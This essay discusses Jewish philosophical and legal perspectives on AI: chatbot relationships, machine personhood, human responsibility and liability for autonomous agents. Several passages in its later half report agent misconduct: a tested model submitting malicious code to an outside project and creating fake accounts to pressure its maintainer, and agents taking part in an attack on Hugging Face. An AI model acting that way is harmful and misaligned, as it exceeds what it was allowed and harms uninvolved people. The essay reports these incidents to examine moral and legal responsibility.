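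It is hard to say what separates the tree from the mica. Buber contrasts the mica with a being "that is alive", a test that a tree meets and a chatbot does not. If that is the distinction, a reader who follows Buber closely would have to restate Mitelman's argument in terms of life rather than consciousness. Mitelman could instead limit his claim to mutual relationships, such as those with a spouse or a friend. Neither a tree nor a chatbot can offer one, but a chatbot answers as a friend would, so its user is more likely to mistake a one-sided relationship for a mutual one.

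### Navon's mindless and mindful machines

The claim that no Thou comes back may also stop being true. *How to Say Thou to a Conscious Machine*, an essay on Buber, accepts that nobody is "at home" in today's chatbots, but argues that Buber's allowance for encounters between very different beings could extend to a conscious machine. Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, similarly divides AI into the "mindless machines of today" and the "mindful machines of tomorrow". The mindful machines would have human-level consciousness, and Navon argues that Jewish thought would count them as persons.

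He reaches this conclusion through the image of God. In his view, the competing interpretations of the image, such as intellect or freedom, all describe capacities of the soul. He then equates the soul with what philosophers now call human-level consciousness, noting that John Locke helped shift discussion from souls to minds. A being with moral intelligence and a non-human body would be a person but not a human. If the image is the soul, it seems to follow that such a machine would also bear the image.

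Some authorities disagree. Tzvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, held that only someone born of a human mother could have human status, a view that Navon regards as an anomaly. Equating the soul with consciousness is also questionable, since a believer could accept that a machine was conscious and still doubt that God had given it a soul. Moshe Cordovero, a sixteenth-century mystic, could not imagine how anyone could bring a soul down into an artificial body. Navon cites another opinion, from the medieval Spanish rabbi Meir Abulafia, that God would supply the soul if the maker were perfectly righteous.

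Navon's main source is a story in the Talmud. The sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. If the creature had been a person, this would have been murder, so Navon reads the conversation as a test of personhood. A chatbot would have answered fluently, and Navon accepts that conversation is no longer a sufficient test and that many people think no test for consciousness is conclusive. He suggests that Rabbi Zeira either had a supernatural way of detecting the potential for speech or already knew that his friends had made the creature.

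Without a test for consciousness, people may have to decide how to treat machines while still in doubt. Navon applies a rule of Jewish law that calls for strictness when someone risks breaking a biblical commandment. He concludes that people should treat a machine as a full person if there is reasonable doubt about whether it has human-level consciousness. The rule does not specify how much doubt is reasonable, and Navon considers today's machines mindless. He still asks people to treat mindless machines decently, because cruelty to things that look and talk like people can damage a person's character.

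Following Navon's rule could lead people into the mistake that Mitelman warns against. If they treat a possibly conscious machine as a person, they may find it easier to confide in it as a Thou, even if it is not conscious. But the rule covers what people may do to a machine and does not require them to befriend it. Someone can refuse to abuse a chatbot, in case it has experiences, and still take her grief to another person.

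## Human responsibility for a new technology

Navon asks how people should treat machines, while Mitelman says more about what people should do when they bring a new technology into the world. He begins with the garden of Eden, where God settles Adam *l'ovdah u'l'shomrah*, "to work it and to tend it" (Genesis 2:15). In the Sinai and Synapses webinar, Mitelman reads the first verb as a command to be technological. A definition of technology he likes is the human ability to improve the natural world. He also says toolmaking is part of human evolution and gives the example of *Homo habilis*, the "handy man".

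The second verb can also mean "to guard". According to Mitelman, many rabbis think Adam has to guard the garden against the work itself, which can go too far. The verse that commands technology therefore also limits it. Another rabbi, writing in the Arizona Jewish Post, applies the same verse to AI but concludes that humans are uniquely placed to "steward and nurture" the technology. In Mitelman's reading, people instead protect the world from their own excesses.

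### Whether technology always outpaces ethics

Two verses later, God forbids Adam to eat from the tree of knowledge of good and bad. Mitelman connects this to an idea he says he heard elsewhere and found revelatory, that "technology always outpaces ethics". He explains that people cannot know whether something will be good or bad for humanity until it exists. Adam has to work the land before he finds out whether what he did was good.

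The order of events in Genesis doesn't fit this well. God forbids the fruit and names the penalty before anyone has eaten it. The first things humans make in the story are loincloths of fig leaves, which they sew in Genesis 3:7 because the fruit has opened their eyes, so moral knowledge comes before technology. Mitelman could reply that Adam had a command but no understanding of it, since he had not yet eaten from the tree. That is a fair reading, but it supports only the weaker claim that people may understand a danger late, even if they had a rule about it early.

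Biologists managed something like this in the 1970s, soon after they learned to join DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a letter of July 1974 in which Paul Berg and other scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria a kind of resistance that their species did not already have. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The scientists met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) describes this date as a turning point for science and society. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference adopted the principles that researchers should design containment into their experiments and match its strength to the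 estimated risk.

They agreed on these rules before they knew how great the danger was, so "always" is too strong. But scientists had already done the first such experiments, and some doubted that anyone could assess the hazards by reasoning alone. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, asking how anyone could find out "without experimenting". Containment let scientists learn about the danger at lower risk. Mitelman is right that people often learn what a technology does only by using it, but they can decide beforehand how carefully to use it.

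Restraint was also easier for the biologists because, as Marcus points out in *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, they regulated themselves well before anyone was selling their technology. He recalls going to a talk about Asilomar in 1975, as a graduate student at MIT, where a third of the audience came, like him, from the AI laboratory. With AI, he writes, "the horse is already out of the barn", and he expects self-regulation to fail because of conflicts of interest. He wants evaluation of new systems to be mandatory and to include people from outside the field.

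### A difference of degree or of kind

Mitelman is also wary of alarm. He opens the webinar with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. He says newspapers made up the mass panic for which the broadcast is famous, though some worried listeners did telephone radio stations and the police. The newspapers had a motive, because radio delivered the news sooner, and a family bought a radio once in ten or fifteen years but a newspaper every day.

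The story is a good reason to ask who gains from a warning, but the interests are less clear with AI, because some of the best-known warnings come from people who sell it. Hollander notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have called on governments to respond to the risk of AI escaping human control. Marcus distrusts such warnings too, and doesn't think it is a coincidence that companies began to talk of a threat to human existence just as the press was noticing their models' weaknesses. But a self-serving warning can still be correct. A false story about radio is also weak evidence about AI, and Mitelman then asks whether AI differs from earlier technologies in degree or in kind.

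Mitelman gives four reasons to suspect that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, but leaves the question open. Americans have adopted chatbots at unprecedented speed. People treat technologies as tools, yet LLMs feel relational and human. Earlier tools solved narrow problems, while some companies are trying to build a general intelligence that could solve any kind of problem. People build tools to meet their own needs, but AI's goals "may not match with humanity's goals".

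Speed is a difference of degree, though it matters a lot if rules take years to write. The relational quality isn't entirely new either, since ELIZA had it in the 1960s. Generality has a partial precedent in the ordinary computer, which can do almost anything but needs someone to write a program for each use. Conflicting goals are the best candidate for a difference in kind, since a hammer that slips isn't looking for a way around its owner's instructions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, but the people it targeted had nothing to do with the test.

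This danger does not depend on consciousness, since a machine that experiences nothing can still pursue a goal in ways that hurt people.

### Who answers for what a machine does

Mitelman offers no theory of machine responsibility in the webinar. He has taught about human responsibility in one session of BSBI's synagogue series *Wisdom in Winter* (2026), which covered whether neuroscientific "explanations" of behaviour would become "excuses". His reading of Genesis 2:15 implies only that the duty to guard falls on Adam, not on his tools.

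*Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) is a detailed responsum, a formal answer to questions of Jewish law. The Conservative movement's law committee approved it by 18 votes to none in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

Nevins starts from the law of agency. The Talmud treats a person's agent as equivalent to the person, so a man can betroth a woman or buy a lamb through someone else. This rule does not cover wrongdoing. If one man sends another to steal an ox, the thief is liable, because he should have obeyed God instead. A courtyard can also acquire ownerless property on its owner's behalf, so the rabbis asked what happens if the property turns out to belong to someone else. Ravina held that the courtyard's owner is liable because the courtyard itself has no legal obligations. Rav Sama's reason was that an agent takes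 the blame only if he could have refused, which a courtyard cannot do.

Nevins applied both reasons to machines. A self-driving car has neither obligations nor free will, so punishing it for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat. Liability therefore stays with people. He found it harder to say which people, since one company may design the car, another build it and a third sell it to its rider. He proposed holding liable whoever was most responsible for the specific action, and developing some form of joint liability.

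Some of his assumptions about machines are out of date. He wrote that they usually followed predetermined "if…then" rules, and that they could neither set independent goals nor refuse orders within their operating limits. Developers train LLMs instead of writing such rules for them. LLMs also refuse requests, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with one of the research tasks in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment. When Nevins wrote in 2019, such a refusal was still hypothetical, and his example was an AI assistant that declines to take an alcoholic to a liquor store. Agents now also choose many of their own intermediate steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the task in the AISI test was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model itself decided to add the fake accounts.

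Under Rav Sama's reasoning, a machine that can refuse is less like a courtyard, although a refusal that comes from training may not amount to free will. The ability to refuse makes no difference under Ravina's reasoning, because the machine has no legal obligations and no money to pay damages. Nevins reads the Talmud's editor as requiring an agent to be able both to resist the mission and to bear the consequences. So Nevins's conclusion still stands, though it has less support than before.

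Dividing the blame among people has become harder. Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. Anthropic had trained the model, Mythos 5, but AISI chose the test conditions, which included open internet access and some disabled safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A human agent who knew that would himself be liable, but Mythos 5 cannot be, so the liability returns to the people who built it and the people who ran it.

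Nevins also compares machines to animals, whose owners owe more for foreseeable damage than for unexpected damage. In Exodus, the owner of an ox known to gore pays in full. By that rule, a developer or tester might claim to be surprised the first time an agent attacks a stranger, but not after publishing a report about the attack. Nevins still uses the comparison. The notice for his January 2026 lecture, Or Zarua's *Don't Delegate Your Soul* (2026), lists the law on domesticated animals among Judaism's "essential restraints". It also warns that people who delegate decisions to machines may lose some of their own abilities.

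### Study and work

German raises the same concern about students. He and Mitelman learned to read, write and think before LLMs existed, so they can judge what a model produces. Students who grow up with LLMs may not be able to do that.

Mitelman values the process of study. He says Judaism is less about learning, in the sense of knowing the answer, than about studying, which means grappling with the text. AI can help by turning up information that leads to new questions. He contrasts searching for a particular book on Amazon with browsing in a bookshop, and thinks people need to get better at browsing. He likes the weekly Torah portion and *Daf Yomi*, the practice of studying one page of Talmud a day, partly because students don't choose the text. Using a chatbot is more like searching, since it usually waits for a request. It also gives a finished answer to anyone who wants one, so whether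 it helps with study in Mitelman's sense depends on the student's willingness to keep studying after getting one.

Mitelman has no attachment to the printed book. When a listener asked what responsibility rabbis have to keep Jews "the people of the book" in a post-literate world, he was deliberately provocative and answered "none". He said that sacrifice was a technology too, and that Jews created something new when it disappeared.

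Another listener asked about layoffs. German replied that there is no dignified human life without work. Mitelman referred to three Hebrew words: *melachah*, the productive labour that Jews stop on the Sabbath; *avodah*, work or service, from the same root as the verb for Adam's work in the garden; and *amal*, toil or striving. He suggested that if work changes, people may come to value human imperfection, creativity and "the importance of pausing".

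This answer addresses meaning but not income. The Sabbath is a rest from six days of work, and a translator who has lost her clients isn't resting. Marcus offers a precedent closer to her problem. Medieval rabbinic courts would forbid a second kosher butcher to set up in a town that could support only one, because they ranked a sustainable living above market efficiency. He argues by analogy against letting huge numbers of robot truck drivers into town at once. The analogy would need a great deal of work to become a policy, but it suggests an action that people with power over the market could take.

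### Hollander's objection

In November 2026, Hollander complained that Jews dwell on philosophical questions about AI, though he considered it worthwhile to discuss them and to ask how communal institutions could use the technology. After incidents such as the July attack on the software company Hugging Face, in which 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, he wants Jews to ask what responsibility they have for making AI safe. He would like them to mobilise for regulation as they did for civil rights.

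Hollander does not name Mitelman in this complaint, but much of it fits him. Kol Ami's *First Thursdays* advertised a December 2025 talk by Mitelman on whether AI has intelligence, consciousness or a soul. Hollander has also written about the spiritual side of AI. His blog post *Preparing for the AI Famine* discusses *ameilut*, the religious value of toiling over Torah, which is close to what Mitelman says about study.

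Mitelman says little about AI safety. He raises the possibility of conflicting goals in one sentence of his opening talk, says that superintelligence can wait until later, and never returns to either. An undated notice from Sinai and Synapses does advertise a session with him on whether Jewish leaders have "anything to say to Silicon Valley and legislators", given that religion and law are slow "almost by definition", but it gives no answer.

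Other Jews had begun to answer it before Hollander wrote. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports that Rabbi Joseph Potasnik spoke in April to an interfaith gathering that included representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI. On the AI policy podcast *Scaling Laws*, Kalman (2026) discussed kosher supervision as a model for certifying AI systems. Neither amounts to the campaign Hollander wants, though certification is a practical proposal about safety.

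Mitelman could accept most of Hollander's demand and keep his own questions. His slogan makes this harder, because if technology *always* outpaced ethics, there would be little point in pressing for rules before the harm was clear. Genesis 2:15 supports Hollander's demand better, since Adam has to guard the garden from the day he starts work in it.
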